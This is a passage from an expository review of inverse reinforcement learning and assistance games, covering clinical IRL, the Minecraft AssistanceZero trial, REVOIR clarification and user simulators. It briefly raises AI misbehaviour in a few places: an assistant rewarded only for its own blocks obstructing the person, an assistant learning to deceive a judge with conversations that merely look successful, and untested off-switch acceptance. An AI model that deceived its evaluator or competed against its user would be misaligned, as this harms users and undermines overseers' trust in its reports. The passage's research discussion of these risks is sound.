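Medicine lacks most of these advantages. Doctors can't predict exactly how a patient will respond to a drug, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, notes that a patient's full clinical state is often impossible to observe. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) adds that many applications have little data and no accurate simulator. Even methods with good long-run guarantees can perform very badly at first, which matters a great deal when early decisions affect patients.

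*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers can't safely experiment with new treatments, so they have to learn from past records. They could ask doctors to compare courses of treatment instead, but collecting enough of these judgements is expensive.

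Medical records also leave out things doctors know. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, and the doctor holds back fluids because of a heart condition that isn't in the database. An IRL program trained only on the database may infer that the doctor made a mistake, or cares little about blood pressure. Adding more patients wouldn't help if their records had the same gap.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to estimate the size of such gaps by calculating how much extra information the records would need for the doctors' decisions to look optimal. The researchers tried it on a cancer simulator and on the records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The estimated amount of missing information fell when they included more data relevant to the decision, and stayed about the same when they added variables with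 little predictive value. This suggests that some of the doctors' apparent mistakes reflect gaps in the records. However, the researchers warn that the method may need much more data when the records contain many variables.

### Avoiding the inner loop

Economists faced the problem of repeated planning before IRL existed. Rawat and Rust compare IRL with *dynamic discrete choice* models, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. One such model predicted how lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would affect Denmark. Under common assumptions, the two fields use the same formula for the probability of each action but interpret it differently. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to things that the person knows and the observer doesn't, whereas IRL researchers usually treat the person's choices as genuinely random.

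The standard method in economics also solved a planning problem for every candidate reward function. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by estimating directly from the data how often people chose each option, then using those frequencies to work out the long-term value of each choice. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the program then solves only a few sets of equations, once, at the start. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the repeated planning in another way and has been up to 1,000 times faster.

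The 2025 paper on classification and regression applies a similar idea using standard machine-learning tools. The designer first has to fix some part of the reward function, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero in every state. The method then has three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability π(a | s) that the person takes each action in each state.
2. A series of regressions estimates

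   Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ · E[ Q(s′, nothing) ]

   where s′ is the next state.
3. The reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing).

Suppose someone with coffee beans in the kitchen makes coffee 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. Without beans, they go out and buy some half the time and otherwise do nothing. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose nothing further happens after they make coffee or do nothing.

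| Situation and action | log π | Q | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has beans, makes coffee | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Has beans, does nothing | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
| No beans, buys some | −0.7 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| No beans, does nothing | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The regression shows that this person dislikes shopping but goes half the time for the coffee. The frequencies alone might suggest indifference. The program never has to find the best policy for a candidate reward function, because the regression only evaluates the fixed policy of doing nothing.

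The inferred rewards depend on the assumption that doing nothing is worth zero. If going without coffee gives this person a headache, that assumption is wrong. Rawat and Rust warn that such a mistake makes the inferred rewards wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The 2025 paper allows other assumptions, including one based on a separate data set of outcomes. It also proves that designers who only want to compare policies in the same environment can skip the last two steps and use log π as the reward.

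The researchers tested the method only in simulation. They compared it with an older method, DeepPQR, which relies on data in which people take the reference action, such as doing nothing. With 200 recorded sequences in which that action was rare, the new method had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions and more data, the new method's error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's rose above 4.

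This approach may not have helped Google. The turn a driver takes at a junction depends on their destination, so the classifier would have to learn turning probabilities for every destination, and most pairs of junction and destination would have few or no trips. Avoiding the inner loop would save computation but require more data.

Some newer methods also learn directly from recorded steps, without modelling the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods assume people know how likely each outcome of their actions is. Designers still need a model of the environment to predict behaviour after the environment changes. In Rawat and Rust's example, a self-driving car learns its rewards from city traffic. If those rewards mix up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside.

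## An assistance game trained in Minecraft and tested with people

In the Minecraft trial by Laidlaw and colleagues, the machine works alongside a person as a second player, unlike Google's system, which only learns from drivers. It helps the person build a house whose plan only the person can see. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024) reported results with simulated builders only. The 2025 paper added a study with 16 people.

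### The building game

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At every step, a player can do nothing, move one position in any of six directions, place a block, break one or hand one to the other player. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, of which about 12,000 place or break a particular block. Nearly all the rest hand over a block, which is useful only in a version of the game where blocks are scarce. Players can take only a small share of these actions at any moment, because they have a limited reach and can't break air.

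The houses come from an earlier study whose participants built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger ones to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 positions, and kept a separate set for testing. They put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, but that figure counts ways of arranging blocks, nearly all of which don't resemble houses. The assistant has to learn what houses tend to look like, then work out which one the person is building.

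Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the state s into the finished house θ. This is the *edit distance* between them. Each step earns both players

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the next state. A correct action therefore earns 1 and a mistake costs 1, whichever player is responsible.

The assistant needs much less information for some kinds of help than for others. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof, but to add the final decorations it has to know exactly what the person wants.

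### Why a standard algorithm learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, at this stage a neural network that imitated recordings of people. This turned the game into a POMDP with the house as the hidden part of the state. They then trained an assistant with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO lets a network play many games and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. It doesn't search ahead, and in its basic form it doesn't explicitly predict the goal.

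The PPO assistant built almost nothing, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to noise in the reward. Suppose an assistant has watched long enough to place the right block 60 per cent of the time. It earns 1 for a right block and −1 for a wrong one, an average of 0.2, and needs about a hundred attempts to distinguish that average from zero. The human's actions add to the noise, because they count towards the same reward and the assistant can influence them only indirectly.

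An untrained assistant makes far more mistakes. If it is right one time in ten, each attempt loses 0.8 reward on average, which is large enough to show up after a handful of tries. The assistant therefore learns to stop building long before it could learn to recognise a house.

To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn in a footnote that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Suppose the house needs 100 more blocks. Under the shared reward, the assistant earns 100 points when the house is finished, whoever places the blocks. If it earns points only for blocks it places itself, it loses a possible point whenever the person places one. It could then earn more by getting in the person's way and building everything itself.

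Laidlaw and colleagues don't report that any assistant did this, and the ones they trained this way were barely active. The shared reward makes training harder, but it also removes the assistant's reason to compete with the person.

They compared 21 variants of PPO. The best variant used the altered reward, had no memory of earlier steps, and received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. It built 7.2 per cent of the house. The worst did more damage than good, with a net contribution of −14.4 per cent.

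### How AssistanceZero works

PPO has to use one noisy signal to learn both what the person is building and how to help. *AssistanceZero* learns them separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and the winning condition. In the assistance game, the person's next action and the house that earns the reward are unknown, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both.

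The network takes in the history h of everything that has happened in the game, and has four outputs:

- a policy, π(aᴿ | h), which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- a value, V(h), which estimates the discounted reward still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

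The goal prediction makes the huge number of possible goals manageable. The reward is a sum over positions, so the assistant can calculate an action's expected reward from ten probabilities at each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in total, instead of needing a separate probability for every possible house.

To choose an action, the assistant searches as follows:

1. Starting from the present situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

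   Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ | h) · √N / (1 + n)

   where Q is the average result of that action in the search so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any action from this situation, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
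3. It works out the next state from the rules of the game, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal prediction.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before. There it uses V to estimate the remaining reward, then updates Q for every action that led to that point.
5. After 100 such runs, it chooses an action, favouring those that the search tried most often.

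Suppose the assistant has built a stone wall, and the network gives a 30 per cent chance that the top row doesn't belong there. Breaking a block in that row is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the assistant leaves it alone. Then the person breaks one block, and the network raises the probability for the rest of the row to 90 per cent. Breaking another block is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant starts removing them. These probabilities are made up, but Laidlaw and colleagues published a video of their assistant making and correcting this mistake in this way.

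The search scores a simulated human action using the goal prediction made after that action, because a person who places a block gives evidence that the block belongs there. It scores the assistant's own action using the prediction made before it, because the assistant's choice adds no information about the house.

After each round of play in training, the program adjusts the policy towards the choices that the search made, and the value estimate towards the reward that the players earned. It also adjusts its predictions of the house and of the human model's actions towards the real ones, which the simulator provides.

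The goal prediction tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the predictions the network had made during play. In a separate test, the assistant built 25 per cent of the house with this penalty and 18 per cent without it. An assistant with no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing.

### Results with a simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training. The same imitation model that the assistants had trained with played the role of the human.

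| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the human model did 21 per cent less work and the pair finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the policy choose every action, so its advantage over PPO comes from what it learned rather than from extra computation during the game. Unlike the exact solvers for small games, AssistanceZero does not guarantee that its policy is close to the best response.

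### Choosing a human model

These results depend on an imitation model that finished only 71 per cent of the house by itself. Real people finish more, so an assistant trained with this model might learn to help someone much slower than its users. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models of three kinds.

Two of the models were trained to build houses using only reward and no human data, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational because its training also rewarded some randomness.

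Three more models used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person will do in each situation. The data came from 18 recorded games by five people. In nine games the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games, and one from all 18.

Because this is very little data, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the models on copies with the block types randomly swapped, so that a stone house might also appear as a wooden one. This made the predictions considerably more accurate.

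The last three used *piKL*, which runs a tree search for actions that earn reward but starts from the predictions of a behaviour-cloning model. A single constant controls the balance between earning reward and imitating people.

The table compares the best data-based model of each kind with the two reward-seeking models. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a model predicts people's actions. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took.

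| Model | Cross-entropy, person building alone | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, the behaviour-cloning model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15 per cent, and AlphaZero gave it about 0.1 per cent. The reward-seeking models also built more than twice as much in five minutes as people did. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until the model was in situations that no person had been in, and it built too slowly. piKL predicted people's actions almost as well and built at about the same speed as people.

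Some of the agreement on speed comes from tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of the constant that balances reward against imitation, and chose one that predicted people fairly well and matched their building speed. A lower value made the model faster than people, and a higher one made it slower. The prediction scores are a stricter test because the researchers measured them on people left out of training. According to the instructions for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, they held out one of the five participants at a time.

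Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-seekers produced the worst. This is practical evidence for the theoretical worry about wrong human models. But the effect was fairly mild. In most of the 64 pairings, the assistant still reduced the human model's work without leaving the house less complete. The test also favours piKL somewhat, because six of the eight models learned from the same five people.

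The recordings also suggest that people may not have changed their building much to teach the helper. The behaviour-cloning model trained only on solo games predicted the actions of people with a helper almost as well as the model trained on games with a helper, with cross-entropies of 2.15 and 2.06 (lower is better). But these figures are averages over every action, so they could mask an occasional deliberate signal.

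The chosen piKL model doesn't plan to teach either, because its search assumes the other player will do nothing. Any teaching in its behaviour would have to come from the recordings it imitates. Its assistant is therefore close to a literal robot, which Milli and Dragan's theorem suggests is the safer choice.

### Comparison with imitation-trained assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues also made Minecraft versions of the two RLHF stages that come before human ratings, which are prediction and the imitation of good examples. For the prediction stage, they had the behaviour-cloning model play 10,000 games, removed the house plan from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The resulting assistant acts only when it can confidently predict what the person will do next, much as a code-completion tool finishes a programmer's line.

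In the second stage, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they trained this network further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the nine recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of settings and kept the best.

They compared these assistants with one they had trained using AssistanceZero. The best piKL model played the human in both training and the test. Working alone, this model placed or broke blocks 245 times and completed 90 per cent of the house.

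| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In this comparison, AssistanceZero had far more to learn from. The SFT assistant imitated nine games by one expert, while AssistanceZero practised over millions of steps with a simulator that scored every block. An SFT assistant trained on thousands of expert games might have done much better. But expert demonstrations are expensive, so a method that can replace them with simulated practice has an advantage wherever a good simulator exists.

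### The study with 16 people

Sixteen people took part in the final test and received $20 each. Each person built a different house from the test set five times, following a transparent blueprint shown in the game. The first attempt was practice. In the other four, they built the house alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player, in an order that varied from person to person. Comparing each participant's own attempts reduces the effect of differences in skill, and varying the order spreads the benefit of having built the house before across the four conditions.

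Nobody told the participants which assistant they were playing with. None of the assistants, including the human expert, could see the blueprint or had seen the house before.

Participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human expert (90 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.4, ±0.3 and ±0.5, respectively). AssistanceZero closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the SFT assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it in one place as nearly as helpful as the expert and in another as leaving a sizeable gap. The second description seems more accurate.

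Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of this reduction only in a chart. In simulation, the same assistant reduced the piKL model's placements and breakages by 27 per cent, but the figure may not be the same for real people. The measure also leaves out walking, and a person who places fewer blocks doesn't necessarily finish sooner.

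Participants were particularly impressed by the assistant's response to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but the theory predicts it, since a correction is evidence about θ. The assistant also dug out foundations once the person had outlined them, and continued a roof while the person worked on another part of the house.

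Such behaviour doesn't require the assistant to assume that anyone is teaching, although Laidlaw and colleagues present it as an understanding of pragmatic communication. A person who breaks a block at the top of a wall probably wants a lower wall, whether or not they meant to send a message, and walls in the training houses presumably tend to be the same height along their length.

### What made the problem easier

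Laidlaw and colleagues knew where the goals came from, because they drew the training and test houses from the same collection and gave each participant a blueprint to build from. A participant who wanted a bridge would have been a harder test. The network gives every arrangement of blocks some probability, so it could in principle infer the new goal, unlike a robot whose set Θ leaves out the true goal. But it would start by giving walls and roofs a high probability, and nobody has measured how long the assistant would keep trying to build a house.

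The blueprint also never changed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that the standard framework can't represent goals that emerge or change during an interaction, because it assumes a single fixed goal from a set known in advance. Someone building their own house, for example, might well change their mind about the windows after seeing the walls.

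A second advantage was the exact reward. During training, the simulator had access to the target house, so it could score every block immediately and without error. It could also supply the correct answer for the network's goal prediction. Few real tasks come with such a score. A household robot can't look up the edit distance between a kitchen's current state and the state its owner wants. The real participants didn't provide a score either, but training had finished before they took part.

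Training took a modest amount of computation, about 8.2 million steps of play with 100 runs of the search at each step, judging by the published settings. The released copy may have trained for longer, since its file name suggests 2,000 rounds of training, whereas the paper gives 500. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the game so that university laboratories could afford to use it, and their simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft itself. In the tests they reduced the search to 20 runs per step, roughly what a consumer graphics card, the GeForce 1080 Ti, can manage in real time.

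The training settings also favoured immediate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value, although a game can last 1,500 steps. This suits a task where each block brings an immediate reward. A task where the assistant has to prepare for something much later would need a higher discount factor, which usually makes the reward signal noisier.

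### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for not training an RLHF assistant for Minecraft. First, RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, but this game has a second player. Second, raters of language models usually compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater would have trouble deciding whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. Third, they cite research in which SFT alone brought language models close to the performance of RLHF.

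The second reason is a good argument against comparing single actions, but raters could have compared longer stretches of play, such as a minute of building. The third is weaker, because the SFT assistant in this trial contributed only about 3 per cent of the house, so it had much more room to improve than a language model that already answers well. The trial therefore supports assistance games over imitation in this setting, but it does not settle how they compare with RLHF.

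### Safety properties the trial did not test

The Minecraft trial hardly tests the claims that a machine in an assistance game will ask questions, avoid deceiving people and accept being switched off. The players couldn't send messages, so the assistant couldn't ask questions or tell lies. Participants could see what it built, which left it little opportunity to hide mistakes. The game had no off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not report how the assistant behaved when someone wanted it to stop.

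The experiments did show that the assistant learns from corrections, a useful property related to deference. But an assistant that removes a row of blocks after a correction is still pursuing reward in the ordinary way. The harder cases arise when the assistant is confident and wrong, or when it misinterprets the correction because its model of the human is wrong. Researchers could test these cases by giving participants a goal unlike any in the training set and measuring how often the assistant rebuilds what the participants have just broken.

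### Later work

Laidlaw and colleagues released their code, the assistant and the recorded games, but there has been little follow-up on the same benchmark. The clearest example is a public demonstration by Gensyn, which runs a shared computing network. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that starts with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each game, the program trains an updated version on a recording of the player's actions. Gensyn argues that this scales better than RLHF because nobody has to label data. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps or how quickly it improves, so it adds no evidence to the original study.

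Other researchers have continued to study assistance in much smaller building tasks. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to work out which colours. It can wait so long that it has little left to contribute, or commit too early to the wrong pair and lose a lot of time before switching.

AssistanceZero also depends on goals that fit into a grid. Its network can give a probability for each block at each position because every house has the same 1,100 positions, but a request in ordinary English has no such layout. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals and conversations in natural language.

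## Assistance games with language models

People ask chat assistants for anything from a tactful email to a holiday plan. Companies built these assistants with RLHF and related methods, which don't require anyone to write down what users might want. An assistance game requires a description of what users might want and a model of how they behave, and researchers have recently begun to use language models to supply both.

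### What each method needs

When developers train a language model with RLHF, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, π₀ is the original policy and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / λ )

Suppose a model answers a vague request with a clarifying question 2 per cent of the time and guesses the other 98 per cent. If asking gets 3 more reward than guessing and λ is 1, the trained model will ask 29 per cent of the time. If guessing gets 3 more, it will ask 0.1 per cent of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this as redistributing probability among responses the model could already give, so training doesn't have to discover good answers from scratch. The Minecraft assistants trained with PPO had to discover good behaviour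 from scratch.

RLHF also needs little new information from people. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses RLHF for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. It takes 75,815 prompts from a public data set and uses an existing reward model to score every answer. It doesn't train on the human preferences between answers that the data set includes. Choosing the prompts still required care, because training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged other skills, especially coding.

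The table compares what developers must supply for each method.

| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A collection of prompts | A set Θ of possible goals and a prior over it |
| Data from people | Judgements of finished answers | Records of how people act, ideally while being helped |
| Human model | A rule for how raters choose between answers | The probability of each human action, for every goal and situation |
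| Reward | A model trained on the judgements | A function that scores outcomes for each goal |
| Practice | Usually one reply at a time | Whole interactions with a simulated person |

RLHF also models people, since it assumes that raters tend to prefer the better answer. But that model only has to predict how raters will judge a finished answer, while the human model in a conversational assistance game has to predict what a person with any given goal would write in response to anything the assistant might say.

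### How researchers' expectations changed

When Chan started working on assistance games in 2017, the most impressive AI systems were game players such as AlphaGo, which couldn't predict what people want. It seemed that a machine would have to learn human preferences by watching people, so a theory of how to do that looked important. Chan and his colleagues put their paper on assistive bandits online in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model.

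By 2022, language models could imitate human writing competently. Chan recalls that the naive plan at the time was to use a model trained on the internet to predict what people want, and to fine-tune a model to maximise the predicted reward. He considers this closely related to the older plan of running IRL on a record of human behaviour. Both plans used the internet as evidence of human values, but the newer one didn't need an explicit theory of how people turn goals into actions.

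Chan now thinks that researchers have largely abandoned the formal study of reward learning, and for good reason. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he writes that the bandit setting in his original paper may have been too simple to be interesting. He still believes that people often learn what they like only by trying it, but says it isn't at all obvious how to build this into an algorithm. His original paper avoided the problem by using a general-purpose learning method to find the robot's policy. He thinks a simple application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

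Some university researchers still work on assistance games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to the problem of people who are still learning in May 2026, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published their learning algorithms for assistance games that July. Both groups studied highly simplified games, though, so their results don't answer Chan's complaint that the theory is too hard to apply to large models.

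### What laboratories say about their training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company first trained the model on web text, other data sets and material generated by other models. It then trained the model to act according to the values in its "constitution", a published document about how Claude should behave. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) mentions alignment improvements ranging from the choice of pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning.

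Neither document reports using an assistance game. This is weak evidence that the companies don't use one, because both documents give very little detail about training, and a company could train its assistants with simulated users without saying so. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for two other models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

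A constitution also differs from the set Θ in that it sets one standard of behaviour for conversations with everybody, whereas Θ contains the different things a particular user might want. A model trained on a constitution may still infer a user's wishes from the conversation, but these descriptions give no indication that it calculates a probability for each possibility.

### A proposal for replacing RLHF

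Laidlaw and colleagues end their 2025 paper with a sketch of how developers could train a language model in an assistance game. The user and the assistant take turns sending messages until the user ends the game. Each message is an action, and the state is the conversation so far. Each θ is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection.

One language model plays the user, working from a task description that the assistant doesn't see. After the conversation, another language model judges whether the assistant completed the task. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this kind of training to encourage clarifying questions, especially for tasks too complicated to explain in one or two messages. They also expect less deception, because a judge that has the task description wouldn't be misled in the same way as the user.

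Treating messages as actions makes the number of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, compared with about 20,000 actions in the Minecraft game. Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, so a language model can suggest a few sensible ones, but a search then can't consider any others. The judge also gives only one score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which message helped, whereas the assistant in Minecraft received a reward for every correct block.

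The written tasks will leave things out. Suppose a description specifies a cheap flight to Rome but omits the person's dislike of early mornings. The simulated user has no reason to object to a 5 a.m. flight, and the judge has no reason to deduct points, so the assistant learns that departure times don't matter. This is the same problem as with the kitchen robot whose designers forgot cocoa. The description is also fixed, like a Minecraft blueprint, whereas a real traveller might see the prices and decide to go to Naples instead.

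Language models also make unrealistic users. Developers train most of them to be good assistants, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that this training affects how they play the user. The models tend to write cooperative, well-organised messages, while real users often type as little as possible and phrase requests confusingly. An assistant trained with a simulated user that explains everything has little need to learn to ask questions. The paper's remedy is UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of conversations.

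The judge's score, like the reward model's score in RLHF, is only an estimate of whether the assistant did what the person wanted, so the assistant could also learn to deceive the judge by writing conversations that merely look successful. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest avoiding this by letting θ be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant also has a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss. But most requests don't come with tests, and those are the ones for which *Rufus-Air* used RLHF.

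### When to ask a question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a way to use an assistance game without training the assistant at all. Their method, *REVOIR* (September 2026), runs while the assistant is talking to someone, and uses a language model for nearly every part of the calculation:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes several guesses about what the user wants, each written in ordinary language.
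2. It scores how well each guess fits the conversation. The scores become weights, which serve as the assistant's belief.
3. It proposes one or more actions, such as possible answers, and estimates how well each would satisfy each guess. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, gives the reward for acting now.
4. It proposes some questions. For each one, it picks a guess according to the weights, writes the reply that a user with that intention might give, updates the weights, and works out how much acting would then be worth.
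5. It asks the best question if V(ask) is greater than V(act), and otherwise acts.

The value of asking is

V(ask) = E[ V(act) after the answer ] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

If the conversation ends when the assistant acts, V(act) is the reward from step 3. If the user can correct the assistant, V(act) also includes the expected reward from trying again, minus a penalty for the correction.

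Suppose someone asks for a hot drink, and the assistant gives weights of 0.6 to coffee, 0.3 to tea and 0.1 to cocoa. The right drink is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking which drink the person wants takes off 0.1, a deduction that includes the effort of answering. Correcting a mistake also takes off 0.1. If the assistant asks, it is sure to make the right drink, so asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

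| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.6 | 0.9 | Ask |
| No corrections, but coffee has a weight of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Make coffee |
| The person can correct a mistake | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 | 0.9 | Make coffee |
| The same, but a wasted drink costs another 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 | 0.9 | Ask |

Many earlier methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most, which can waste the user's time. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know which of four equally likely mugs the person would pick, and the person hardly cares. A question about the mug would yield 2 bits of information and the question about the drink only 1.3, so a method that maximises information would ask about the mug. REVOIR would ask about the drink, because the answer changes how good the result will be.

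REVOIR also loosens the limit that Bayes' rule places on Θ. The model can propose new guesses after each message, so a wish that it missed at first can be added later. However, the weights are a language model's estimates rather than exact probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues considered using the probabilities that a model assigns to text, but these often change with irrelevant details such as typos and length.

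### How well REVOIR worked

One test used *ADAPT*, a text simulation in which an assistant prepares meals for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. REVOIR, using Llama-3.1-70B with examples of other people's preferences in its instructions, satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of new simulated users. It satisfied 59 per cent for users whose own preferences were among the examples. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions.

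REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it satisfied only 50 to 52 per cent, about the same as always asking, but with one eleventh of the questions. Each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005, so REVOIR stopped asking mostly because it estimated that further answers would make almost no difference. It also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, whereas the other assistants could ask along the way.

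In another test, the assistants answered ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR answered more accurately than assistants that used ordinary reasoning and rarely asked for clarification. A version that maximised information was about as accurate but asked more questions. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, which is the behaviour in the third row of the drinks table. Ordinary reasoning didn't produce this behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini generally asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort, apparently because it used the effort to compose an answer.

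All the users in these tests were simulated. The researchers had people check parts of the question-answering test. These people agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic judge about an answer's quality in 41 of 57. REVOIR also performed reasonably well with an inattentive simulated user. But it plans only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing with real users is an important next step.

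### Training with simulated users

A *user simulator* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the user while researchers train an assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026) tests how much the choice of simulator matters to real people. Its set-up has all the parts of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. The simulator receives a short written summary of what a real user wanted, which the assistant can't see. The simulator and assistant exchange up to five messages each, and then two language models that know the user's intention score the conversation.

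The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the user simulator. The simplest simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to behave like a user. Another was the same model after further training on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, without knowing which was which. At every turn they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from it.

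People judged the assistant trained with the role-playing model to be about as good as the untrained version. It won 51 per cent of their comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real conversations did moderately better, winning 58 per cent against the untrained version (54.3 to 61.8) and 57 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing model.

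Testing the first assistant only with its training partner would not have revealed the failure. Its score with that role-playing partner rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the 88.7 that the other assistant earned with the same partner. When the fitted simulator played the user, the first assistant scored only 72.9, and the other scored 82.5. The first assistant had learned a good response to the wrong human model, which is the danger that the theory of assistance games predicts.

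### Why a larger role-playing model did not help

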